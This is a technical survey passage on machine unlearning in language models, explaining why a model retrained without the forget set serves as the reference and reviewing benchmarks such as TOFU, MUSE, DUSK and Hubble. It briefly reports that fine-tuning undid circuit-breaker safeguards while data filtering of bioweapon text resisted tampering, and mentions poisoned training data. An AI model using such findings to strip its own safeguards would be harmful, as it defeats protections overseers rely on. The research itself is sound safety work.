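# Retraining from scratch as the reference for machine unlearning in language models

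## What unlearning is and why retraining defines success

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after training. The field grew out of privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Developers now also want to remove the effects of copyrighted text, unlawfully collected data, and examples that attackers planted to corrupt the model. To check whether unlearning has worked, they usually compare the model with a second one trained from scratch without the data in question.

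Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, the email said, and researchers could no longer use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection. Suppose that one of these models diagnoses a disease, and a patient asks for her records to be removed. Deleting her row from the database is easy, but it leaves the model's parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) unchanged unless someone retrains the model, as the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out. Those parameters can hold specific details from the training data as well as general patterns. According to the same report, GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce real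 addresses and phone numbers from its training text.

The developer also cannot simply subtract the patient's contribution. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each using a small random batch of records and starting from the result of the previous steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that once a record has affected one step, all later steps implicitly depend on it.

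### Exact and approximate unlearning

D is the whole training set. The *forget set* F is the part whose influence the developer wants to remove, here the records of one patient, and the *retain set* R is everything else. A is the training algorithm with all its settings, such as the model's architecture and the number of passes through the data. Running A on D gives the *original model*, A(D). An unlearning method U uses the forget set, and often the retain set, to turn the original model into the *unlearned model*, U(A(D), F, R). Running A from scratch on R alone gives the *retrained reference*, A(R), which papers also call the gold standard, the oracle or the retain model.

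Exact unlearning requires that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F, R) ∈ S] = Pr[A(R) ∈ S].

The unlearning method must be exactly as likely as retraining to produce any given kind of model. Ginart et al. and Bourtoule et al. both published definitions of this form in 2019.

The equality is between two distributions of models, not two particular models, because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, and even the timing of parallel processors can change the outcome. A developer who retrains twice on the same retain set will usually get two different sets of weights, and both are valid references. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that comparing two models' weights cannot prove that their training data was the same or that it was different.

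The correct result of a deletion depends on the retain set, and the finished model may not contain enough information to determine it. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) give a simple example in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. A learner classifies numbers as positive or negative and stores only the smallest positive example. The positive examples 3, 5 and 9 produce the model "3", and so do 3, 8 and 9. If the 3 is deleted, retraining gives "5" for the first dataset and "8" for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the finished model and the forget set has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot get both right.

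Exact equality is a severe demand, and most practical methods aim for something looser. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the standard relaxation in their report on a 2023 competition, in which 1,121 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget the face images of some of its users. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

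Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, R) ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[U(A(D), F, R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. Suppose retraining lands in some set S 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearning method must land there between about 17% and 23% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning. For most approximate methods, nobody can derive ε and δ from theory, so researchers estimate by experiment how close the method is to retraining.

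Theorists often use a slightly different comparison. They also run the unlearning method on the retrained model, with an empty request, and compare the two resulting models. A method that returned the same model whatever its input would pass this test, so Radić and colleagues add the condition that an empty request must leave a model nearly unchanged.

### Retraining, and what it costs

Retraining from scratch trivially meets the exact definition. If U discards the original model and runs A on R, the two sides of the equation become the same expression. Every learning algorithm therefore has at least one correct deletion method, and Ginart and colleagues treat the whole difficulty as computational.

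They distinguish deletion sharply from privacy. Even a system that publicly printed its entire dataset could support deletion, provided it stopped printing the deleted record. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one record can change the model, can deliver approximate unlearning with no work at deletion time. But Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, call it overly conservative because the training must hide every possible deletion in advance. It cannot deliver exact unlearning because, as Bourtoule and colleagues observe, the limit on each record's influence would have to be zero, and the model could then learn nothing.

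Exact deletion takes little computation for a few simple models. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, so deleting a record from the store removes its influence completely. For neural networks, Triantafillou and colleagues know of no exact method that avoids retraining at least part of the system. Large models can take weeks to train, and deletion requests keep arriving. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) describe full retraining of large language models as out of reach for any small or medium-sized laboratory or company.

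Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce retraining. The developer splits the training set into separate shards and trains a model on each one independently. The models then vote on the output. The patient's record sits in a single shard, so her request requires retraining only one model. Within each shard, the developer adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy saved before her record was added. With s shards and r slices per shard, this reduces the retraining for one request by a factor of at most (r + 1)s/2.

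For 20 shards of 50 slices, that formula gives 510. The measured savings were far smaller because several requests at once usually affect several shards. Handling eight requests on Purchase, a relatively simple dataset, was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and handling 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number images, was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Each model had learned from a twentieth of the data, and starting from an already trained network cut that loss to about two points. If the forget set touches every shard, the saving from sharding disappears. The method also guarantees only that the result matches what sharded training on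 R would have produced, which may be a weaker model than a single network trained on all of R.

Retraining also reduces accuracy, because the new model cannot learn from the forget set. Regehr and colleagues calculated the reduction for problems with smooth, strongly convex losses. When m of n examples are deleted, the retrained model's expected error above the best achievable level grows as 1/n + (m/n)². The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the extra error from deletion. The paper also proves that, up to constant factors, no unlearning method can improve on retraining's rate until ε is roughly as large as the number of parameters. For a model with only a hundred parameters, that would mean tolerating probability ratios around e^100, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

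Approximate methods avoid retraining by adjusting the original model. The 2023 competition allowed them roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. A developer who could produce A(R) for every request would not need these methods, and the retrained reference is mostly used in research. Researchers retrain at a feasible scale, learn which methods come close to the result, and hope that the ranking holds at scales where nobody can retrain.

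### The case for the benchmark

The patient's request raises the question of what the model would be if the developer had never used her records. The developer can answer this directly by retraining without those records to get A(R). Other ways to answer it are hard to find, because tracing how a subset of the training data shaped a neural network is an unsolved problem. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that measuring the influence that remains after unlearning must therefore be unsolved too. The retrained reference requires no tracing, because a model trained without the forget set is guaranteed not to have been influenced by it.

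The retrained model also sets a target for accuracy on the forget set, and that target is rarely zero. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue that making a model worse on some examples differs from making it behave as if it had never trained on them, and their measurements show how large the difference can be. They trained Swin-T, an image classifier with about 28 million parameters, on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. They then chose a random share of the training images as the forget set and retrained the network without it. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

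| Share of training images removed | Original model, forgotten images | Original model, test images | Retrained reference, forgotten images | Retrained reference, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.96 | 61.24 | 61.48 | 60.89 |
| 10% | 99.98 | 61.03 | 59.54 | 59.27 |
| 50% | 99.99 | 61.20 | 48.34 | 47.95 |

When the forget set is 1% of the training data, the original model classifies it almost perfectly because it has memorised those images. The retrained reference gets about 61% of them right, nearly the same as on test images, which neither model trained on. It never trained on the forgotten images either, but it recognises most of them from what it learned on the remaining data. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. An unlearning method that pushed accuracy on the forget set that low would produce a model that handles new images well but fails on the forgotten ones,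 and that failure would reveal which images had been in the training data.

Some methods *over-forget*, meaning that they score below the retrained reference on the forget set. AMUN, which fine-tunes the model on adversarially altered images, reduced accuracy on the forgotten 1% to 46.4%, and the method that Mirlach and colleagues propose reduced it to 52.9%. AMUN's lower score is the worse result because it is further from the reference. Another method, Bad Teacher, came within about two points of the reference on forgotten images and even closer on test images. A statistical attack could still identify the forgotten images, because the model was less confident about them than about images it had never seen. One matching score is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike, which is why the formal definition covers the whole distribution.

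The lower rows of the table show that when half the data is removed, the right score on the forget set is about 48%, some 13 points lower than when 1% is removed. The reference's score on the test images falls by about as much. Nobody could have set the right forget-set score in advance, because it depends on what a model can still learn from the retain set. The straightforward way to find it is to train a model on the retain set and measure its score.

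Researchers disagree about whether the retrained model is the right target for every purpose. Bourtoule and colleagues set aside data poisoning, where undoing the damage to accuracy would be enough. Language models add another difficulty because they can infer facts that no document in their training data contains. A language model retrained without a person's records may still answer some questions about that person correctly, and it may answer more of them correctly after further training on other text.

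## Building the retrained reference for a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of mostly web text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller collections, such as questions paired with good answers. The forget set may appear in one or more of these stages. To build the retrained reference A(R), a developer has to remove every copy of the forget set and run the rest of the training as before. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same training once some of the text is gone.

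### Pretraining without the forget set

The most faithful reference is a model pretrained from random weights on only the retain set. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model twice, but two research teams published sets of matched models in 2025.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a dangerous subject if its training text never covered it. The researchers pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. The baseline model trained on all of this text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that a filter flagged as related to biological weapons. The project studied safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download, but the researchers note that their models also suit research on unlearning.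 The baseline can serve as the original model, the flagged documents as the forget set and a filtered model as the retrained reference.

The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but worse on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on potentially dangerous biology. A model can beat chance on that test without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing among four options would get 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

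The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the models' biology scores did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen text. When the researchers fine-tuned on the dangerous subject itself, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after pretraining could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it. The WikiText result matters most for unlearning because it shows that a reference pretrained at this scale can keep its starting score on the removed subject while training continues on unrelated text. But it covers only one subject and one unrelated corpus,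 and the filter had removed almost everything on the subject, which left the model little to infer the answers from.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built their pairs of models by adding text instead of removing it. Their eight core models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each combination comes in a standard version and a "perturbed" version, whose training text also contains book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many times each of these items appeared, from zero to 256. The perturbed model can serve as the original model and the standard model as its retrained reference. Items with zero copies form a control group within the perturbed model.

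How much the perturbed models memorised depended strongly on the number of copies, the amount of training data and the size of the model. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller ones. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had seen 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already had most of the biography could almost always recover a missing detail. The gap between the original model and the reference, which an unlearning method has to close, can therefore be wide or barely measurable for the same document.

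The standard model is a slightly imperfect reference when the forget set is only part of the inserted text. If a researcher wants to remove only the biographies, A(R) should still be trained on the book passages and test questions, but the standard model was trained on neither. Wei and colleagues tested how much this is likely to matter by training three models, each with the insertions for a single risk: copyright, privacy or leaked test questions. Each behaved like the fully perturbed model on its own kind of text. This supports using the standard model as the reference for a whole category, although the test covered only 1-billion-parameter models.

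A group without this budget can pretrain a small model on a purpose-made corpus. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained versions of GPT-2 with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies listing details such as birthday, university and employer. They put half of the people in a retain group and divided the rest into three groups of about equal size. People in one of these three, the "high-count" group, appeared ten times as often as the others, with the same facts in freshly chosen sentence templates. The models trained on everyone's biography but only on questions about the retain group. After 100 passes through the data, they could answer about 80% of the questions about everyone else, so they had learned to extract facts from the biographies.

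Krishnan and colleagues then used questions and answers to unlearn one fact at a time, such as each person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20%, both for people who appeared often in the training data and for those who appeared rarely. But when the researchers had the model continue the start of a biography, it gave the correct employer about 20 percentage points more often for the people who appeared often. Text that a model has seen often is harder to unlearn, and a test that uses only questions can miss facts the model can still reproduce.

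The main experiments compare each model with its own scores before unlearning. This shows how far a score fell, but not how far it should have fallen. Retraining a reference model of this size would take little compute, and its score would be easy to interpret because the facts are random, so a model not trained on a person's biography can only guess. The retraining data would have to leave out the biographies of the people to be forgotten, since the questions used for unlearning were never in the training data. The design is limited because a model trained only on templated biographies cannot infer facts about a person from the rest of the web, as a large model sometimes can.

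### Fine-tuning a public model on the retain set

Most research on unlearning in language models uses a stand-in reference that takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a public pretrained model on both the forget set and the retain set, and this copy serves as the original model. They fine-tune a second copy on only the retain set, and this copy is the stand-in. The method works only if the public model was not already trained on the forget set. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE meet this condition in different ways.

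For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In an early trial with a generic prompt, most of the authors had birth years between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could guess these patterns without training on a particular author. Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and supplied title words from a database of real books.

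TOFU fine-tuned two public models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, for five passes through the data in batches of 32 questions. The forget set contains the questions about 2, 10 or 20 fictitious authors, so the stand-in for a retrained model is fine-tuned on the remaining 99%, 95% or 90% of the questions. TOFU calls this stand-in a "retain model" and uses "retrained" only for models that start from scratch. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap between its answers and the correct ones, presumably because the answers repeat names and stock phrases from the questions. Fine-tuning on all the authors raised the score to 0.98.

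In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text and public models that had not trained on it. Their news corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was released before then. They divided the articles at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a separate test set. In their second corpus, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about them. For this corpus, they used ICLM-7B as the base model because its pretraining data did not include the novels.

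The two corpora isolate the forget set to different degrees. Documents written before August 2023 cannot report later news, although they may help a model guess it. A pretraining corpus without the Harry Potter novels can still contain reviews, summaries and quotations from them. Lee and colleagues also deliberately included the fan encyclopaedia, which supplies much of the plot, so that the model would keep general knowledge of the series. Their stand-in scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about the novels, against 59.4 for the original model, and part of that 28.9 may come from knowledge they meant to keep.

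If the training procedure A means "fine-tune this public model", then the stand-in is exactly A(R), and researchers can use it to test whether an unlearning method has removed the effect of fine-tuning data. The result does not extend to pretraining data, because the original model and the stand-in share the same pretraining, and comparing them cannot detect anything they both learned there. Suppose a developer ran the TOFU procedure with a real author about whom Llama-2 had learned facts in pretraining. The stand-in would have those facts too, so an unlearned model that kept them would pass the test.

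The stand-ins also make the forget set unusually compact and recent. A TOFU author appears only in 20 questions and answers in a uniform format, on which the model is trained five times at the end of its training. A real person or subject may appear in thousands of documents spread across pretraining, with links to many other facts. A method that removes knowledge of a TOFU author may fail to remove this more dispersed knowledge. Knowledge from pretraining could also be easier to remove, because later training may already have weakened it.

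### What replaces the removed text

Removing the forget set without replacing it shortens the training run, because the same number of passes through less data gives the reference fewer updates. In TOFU the difference is small. Five passes through 4,000 questions in batches of 32 take 625 steps, and five passes through 90% of the questions take about 563. In the Harry Potter corpus, the novels make up 1.1 million of the 1.6 million tokens, so a model trained on the rest for the same number of passes would get less than a third as many steps as the original model. It would then differ from the original in the amount of training as well as in the training data.

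Removing material can also change performance on the material that stays. On questions about the fan encyclopaedia, the stand-in of Lee and colleagues scored 74.5 and the original model 66.9. One likely reason is that the stand-in was fine-tuned only on the encyclopaedia, whereas the original also had to fit the novels. An unlearned model that scores 66.9 therefore matches the original's performance on these questions but not the reference's.

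A developer can instead keep the number of steps fixed and repeat some of the retain set. O'Brien and colleagues did this in pretraining. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through the rest to reach the baseline's 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, the models saw about 9% of the remaining text twice. The general test scores show no harm from this single repetition. Repeating a small retain set many times would be riskier, since Wei and colleagues found that memorisation grows with the number of copies.

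Developers can also replace the removed documents with new text. O'Brien and colleagues trained another filtered model with a weaker filter for the final 50 billion tokens. They replaced the 4.96% of documents it removed there with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a second, more careful filter had classified as harmless. This kept the share of scientific writing roughly constant. Without such replacements, a model could score low on dangerous biology partly because it had trained on less science of any kind. But because the replacements are so similar to the forget set, some may contain the facts that the developer wanted to remove.

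The Hubble models also use replacement text, though less obviously. Wei and colleagues inserted each item between two documents in an existing training sequence, then cut the sequence back to its original length. The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and displace about as much ordinary text. The standard model therefore trained on a little web text that the perturbed model did not, but the difference is too small to matter much.

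The definition in the previous section treats the number of passes as part of A, so strictly the reference should train for fewer steps. When the forget set is a handful of documents in a large corpus, all these options give nearly the same model. When the forget set is large, a careful developer would train one reference for fewer steps and another with the gap filled, then check whether their forget-set scores agree. If they disagree, part of the score comes from the amount of training rather than the missing data.

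### Finding the copies

A reference is clean only if no other version of the forget set remains in its training data. Wei and colleagues searched their web corpus for documents that matched any item they planned to insert and removed 7,540, less than 0.002% of the total. If an item was so short that it matched many unrelated documents, they dropped the item instead. They inspected the matches by hand and found that few were false matches, but this check doesn't measure how many copies the search missed. For some categories, they avoided the problem by choosing Wikipedia articles and test sets that were newer than the web corpus.

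Even one missed copy can affect a score. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a test question once raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

Searching for matching text also misses paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained further models on biographies that another language model had reworded differently in each copy, and an attacker could still extract the personal details. When there were many copies and the attacker had only the person's name, the attack on the 8-billion-parameter model worked better after training on paraphrases than on exact duplicates. Rewording made the facts easier to extract with a new question, and tests of unlearning try to extract facts in this way. However, models trained on reworded exam questions could not answer the originals. For biographies at least, a reference trained without the exact text but with its paraphrases may learn nearly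 as much as the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered by subject instead of wording. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous biology, and treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspect. Their stronger filter removed every suspect document. Their weaker filter sent the suspect documents from the last part of training to a classifier, a smaller model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to separate dangerous biology from harmless text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

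A subject filter catches paraphrases, but it also catches harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which makes sense for a safeguard. For a test of unlearning, though, the forget set should contain the same documents that were removed from the reference's training data. If the forget set is the 24,453 scientific documents but the reference was trained without more than 8% of a web corpus, a method could unlearn the forget set perfectly and still not match the reference.

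How researchers divide the data also matters. Krishnan and colleagues divided theirs by person, so every version of a person's biography and every question about that person falls into the same set. Lee and colleagues divided the news articles at random. Two BBC reports on the same event could therefore end up in different sets, and the stand-in would then be trained on a report of an event that its training data was supposed to exclude. Dividing by event or by subject would reduce this risk but make the two sets less alike.

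### Keeping the order of training

Whether a model memorises a text depends partly on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six models of 1 billion parameters in which the insertions appeared only during one half or one quarter of pretraining. The model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, but the researchers could extract more of them from the model that saw them only in the last quarter than from one that saw them throughout. A fair reference must therefore be trained on the data in the same order as the original model, with the forget set left out. Wei and colleagues kept the order and content of the training sequences almost identical within their main pairs of models. If the forget set was in the pretraining data, the developer must also rerun every later fine-tuning stage on the new weights.

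Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that training order causes a deeper problem. They apply the same unlearning method to models trained on the same datasets in different orders. The method has access only to the forget set, not the training order, and they ask whether it can bring all the models to the same retrained reference.

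Their proof uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The model has more weights than it needs to fit the data. It trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and a penalty at each stage keeps the new weights close to the previous ones. A second model trains on B and then on A, and ends up with different weights. Both then go through gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights so as to increase the error on the forget set. Write Δ₀ for the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δₜ for the difference after t steps. Then

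Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

X holds the features of the k forget-set examples, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix. The correct answers for the forget set cancel because they change both models' weights in the same way. M leaves the difference between the models unchanged in directions of weight space orthogonal to the forget-set features. In the directions those features span, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than one. If that number is 1.1, fifty steps multiply the difference by about 117.

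The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially. If both were close to the same retrained model, they would be close to each other, so after enough steps at most one can match it. The argument also works if each order has its own reference, because the distance between the references stays fixed while the unlearned models keep diverging. The argument guarantees little about the first few steps, but long gradient ascent ruins a language model anyway, so the practical question is whether order matters early on.

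Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five public models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics problems and refusals of harmful requests. They made four versions of each model by placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other three stages in the same order. They then made each version unlearn the refusals. All four versions have the same training sequence once the refusal stage is removed, so each base model needs only one retrained reference.

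Unlearning nevertheless affected the versions very differently. After one pass of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of refusal phrases had fallen by 14.9 in the version that learned refusals first and by only 2.9 in the version that learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals declined most slowly in the version that learned them last. Different starting points could explain some of this, but in two of the Llama models, even versions with nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged during it. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of learning.

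A smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-3B looked at what disappears. The researchers wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with one refusal (R) and two differently worded answers that comply (C and U). They fine-tuned the model on R, C and U in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn U. In the four orders where the model had not learned U first, only U became less likely. In the two where it had, C fell as well, and both C and U ended up less likely than the refusal. This difference appeared after about five passes and was clear by ten.

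Yu and colleagues call the first result superficial forgetting and the second deep forgetting, and for safety they prefer the second. But C was never in the forget set, so a model retrained without U would still have trained on C and would probably still find it likely. Compared with that model, the "deep" result looks more like over-forgetting. The experiment compares the unlearned models only with one another, so it cannot show which is closest to the retrained reference. It does show that order alone can change the outcome. Leaving U out reduces the six orders to two, R then C and C then R, and the original orders behind each of these include both kinds of result. The experiment is a case study, with 40 requests and one base model.

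The impossibility result covers *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set and ignore the training order. The theorem is about gradient ascent on linear models. For language models, the evidence is experimental and covers gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The last two also lower the probability of forget-set answers, but limit how strongly they do so. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that change the original training to prepare for deletion, and certified methods that assume more access to the model or data. The result therefore does not cover SISA, the sharded training described in the previous section. It also does not cover three of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU, because they train on retained questions during unlearning.

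The paper concludes that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for local methods. Its evidence also supports a narrower reading, that the goal is well defined once the procedure A includes the order of training, but local methods cannot reach it reliably because they lack information about that order. On either reading, a developer who reports that a local method matched the reference has shown this for only one training history.

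### Faults that spoil a reference

The developer can expose several mistakes at once by using the reference's code and settings to train another model on the full training set, including the forget set. This model's scores should match the original model's, apart from the usual variation between random seeds. If they do not, the original and the reference differ in something other than the forget set. The table lists the main faults and the sign of each.

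| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The public base model had already trained on the forget set | Before any fine-tuning, it does better on forget-set questions than on equally hard questions about material newer than its training data |
| Copies or paraphrases remain in the retain set | The reference does better on forget-set items with close matches in the retain set than on items without any |
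| The filter removed too much | The reference does worse than the original on harmless neighbouring topics, such as school biology |
| The unlearning method and the reference used different forget sets | The unlearned model and the reference disagree mainly on documents that appear in only one of the two lists |
| The reference trained for too few steps | It predicts unrelated new text less well than the original does |
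| Repeated text filled the gap | The reference predicts the repeated documents much better than similar documents it saw once |
| Replacement text contains the removed facts | The forget-set score drops when the developer trains another reference without the replacements |
| The order changed, or a later stage is missing | The reference lacks a habit from that stage, such as refusing harmful requests, or its retain-set scores change when the developer restores the order |
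| The code or settings differ | The extra run on the full training set does not reproduce the original model's scores |

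## What the retrained model still knows, and whether it is the right target

A reference with none of these faults can still answer some questions about the forget set, even before any further training. The clearest measurement comes from TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors invented by GPT-4. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found that a model never trained on those questions often gives the right details about the authors, even though it should have had nowhere to learn them.

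### Right answers about unseen authors

Kim and colleagues use a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 180 of the 200 authors as their stand-in reference. They asked it the 400 questions about the other 20 authors, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaked. An answer counts as a leak if it contains a specific detail that matches the correct answer, does not appear in the question, and could not plausibly come from a model that had never seen the answer. The stand-in leaked on 95 of the 400 questions (23.75%), compared with 98.25% for the original model.

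The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each question in five ways without the author's name, for example by asking about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. The stand-in leaked on 3.60% of these indirect questions and the original model on only 15.60%. Without a name, even the original model often answers about someone else. For example, Elvin Mammadov's father was a paramedic, but when asked about the father's job in five rewordings, the original model answered librarian twice, and roofer, psychiatrist and paramedic once each. The judge counted "paramedic" as a leak, although a model that guesses jobs at random will sometimes be right.

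The paper prints several of the stand-in's correct answers. When asked how Mammadov's home city of Baku had inspired him, the stand-in mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which is close to the correct answer. It also answered correctly that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's works for the screen and that Aysha Al-Hashim had occasionally written historical fiction. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's gender, it correctly answered that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community.

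Kim and colleagues attribute these answers to the similarity between the retained and forgotten examples. GPT-4 wrote all the authors in much the same way, so a model can learn the usual answers from 180 of them. Kim and colleagues describe some of the correct answers as unlikely without explicit knowledge, but the printed examples look fairly easy to guess. Baku's history is public knowledge, and "no" is the natural guess for whether a little-known author's books have become films. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from pretraining rather than from the other authors. Testing the public model before fine-tuning would help separate the two, but they report no such score.

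The judge's rule counts a leak only if the model must have been trained on the answer, but the stand-in was trained on none of the answers. Its 95 leaks are details that it guessed and that GPT-4o had judged impossible to guess. The number is still a useful baseline because it shows that the original model would score about 24 of its 98 points without the forget set.

How good the scores of unlearning methods look depends on the baseline. RMU scrambles a model's internal representation of chosen text. ECO detects questions about the forget set and corrupts the prompt before the model reads it. CURE, which Kim and colleagues propose, has the original model draft an answer, looks up the facts to withhold, and rewrites the draft if it contains any of them.

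| Model | Leaks on direct questions (%) | Leaks on indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Stand-in reference | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| ECO | 12.75 | 13.85 |
| CURE | 2.25 | 4.80 |

All four methods over-forget on direct questions. On indirect questions, RMU and ECO leak almost as much as the original model. RMU scores about 20 points below the reference on direct questions and 11 points above it on indirect ones, a pattern that a model never trained on text about these authors would be unlikely to show. Kim and colleagues conclude that RMU and ECO suppress answers to particular prompts and leave the knowledge in place.

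### Facts that other documents also state

Real documents overlap far more than TOFU's separate author profiles do. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK around this overlap. In their example, a newspaper reports on an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A model retrained without the report should not know the report's wording, but should still know when the earthquake happened and how strong it was.

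DUSK consists of five documents about 120 fictitious professors, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in only one each, 12 per document. The forget set is the document written as career timelines, and the retain set is the other four. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents to get the original model and on the four retained ones to get the stand-in for the retrained model.

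Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 for its overlap with the correct one. On professors who appear only in the forget set, the original model scored 83.8 and the stand-in 5.2. On the shared professors, the scores were 98.6 and 98.3, so removing the document barely changed how well the model answered questions about them.

DUSK's score of 5.2 is low partly because the researchers made the details hard to guess. GPT-4 at first gave 2010 as the graduation year of nearly 40% of the professors and made far too many of them Canadian, so the researchers revised their prompts four times to spread these details more evenly. Many of the questions also ask about arbitrary facts such as an office number. TOFU's leakage rate is scored differently, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but DUSK's low score fits the explanation that Kim and colleagues gave for TOFU.

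A single average over the forget set would hide the difference between shared and unshared facts. Sixty of the 72 professors in the forgotten document are shared. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.3 on the facts it should have lost, nearly five times the stand-in's score, and 50.7 on the shared facts, about half the stand-in's score. If the questions were spread evenly over all 72 professors, the unlearned model would average about 46, the stand-in about 83 and the original model about 96. Judged by these averages, the unlearned model would seem to have forgotten far more thoroughly than the stand-in.

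All nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested made both errors. They scored between 24.3 and 55.1 on the forget-only facts and between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared ones. The researchers ran each method until its score on retain-only facts fell below 70, so the test design guaranteed some damage. With most methods, though, the damage was greater on the shared facts than on the retain-only facts.

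### When the removed documents were false

Removing documents can also make a model more knowledgeable. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B, which correctly answered questions on 65.84% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false claims about one of these people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on these passages to get the original model, meaning the model before unlearning. Because the false passages came last in training, the reference is Llama-3-8B before it was trained on them.

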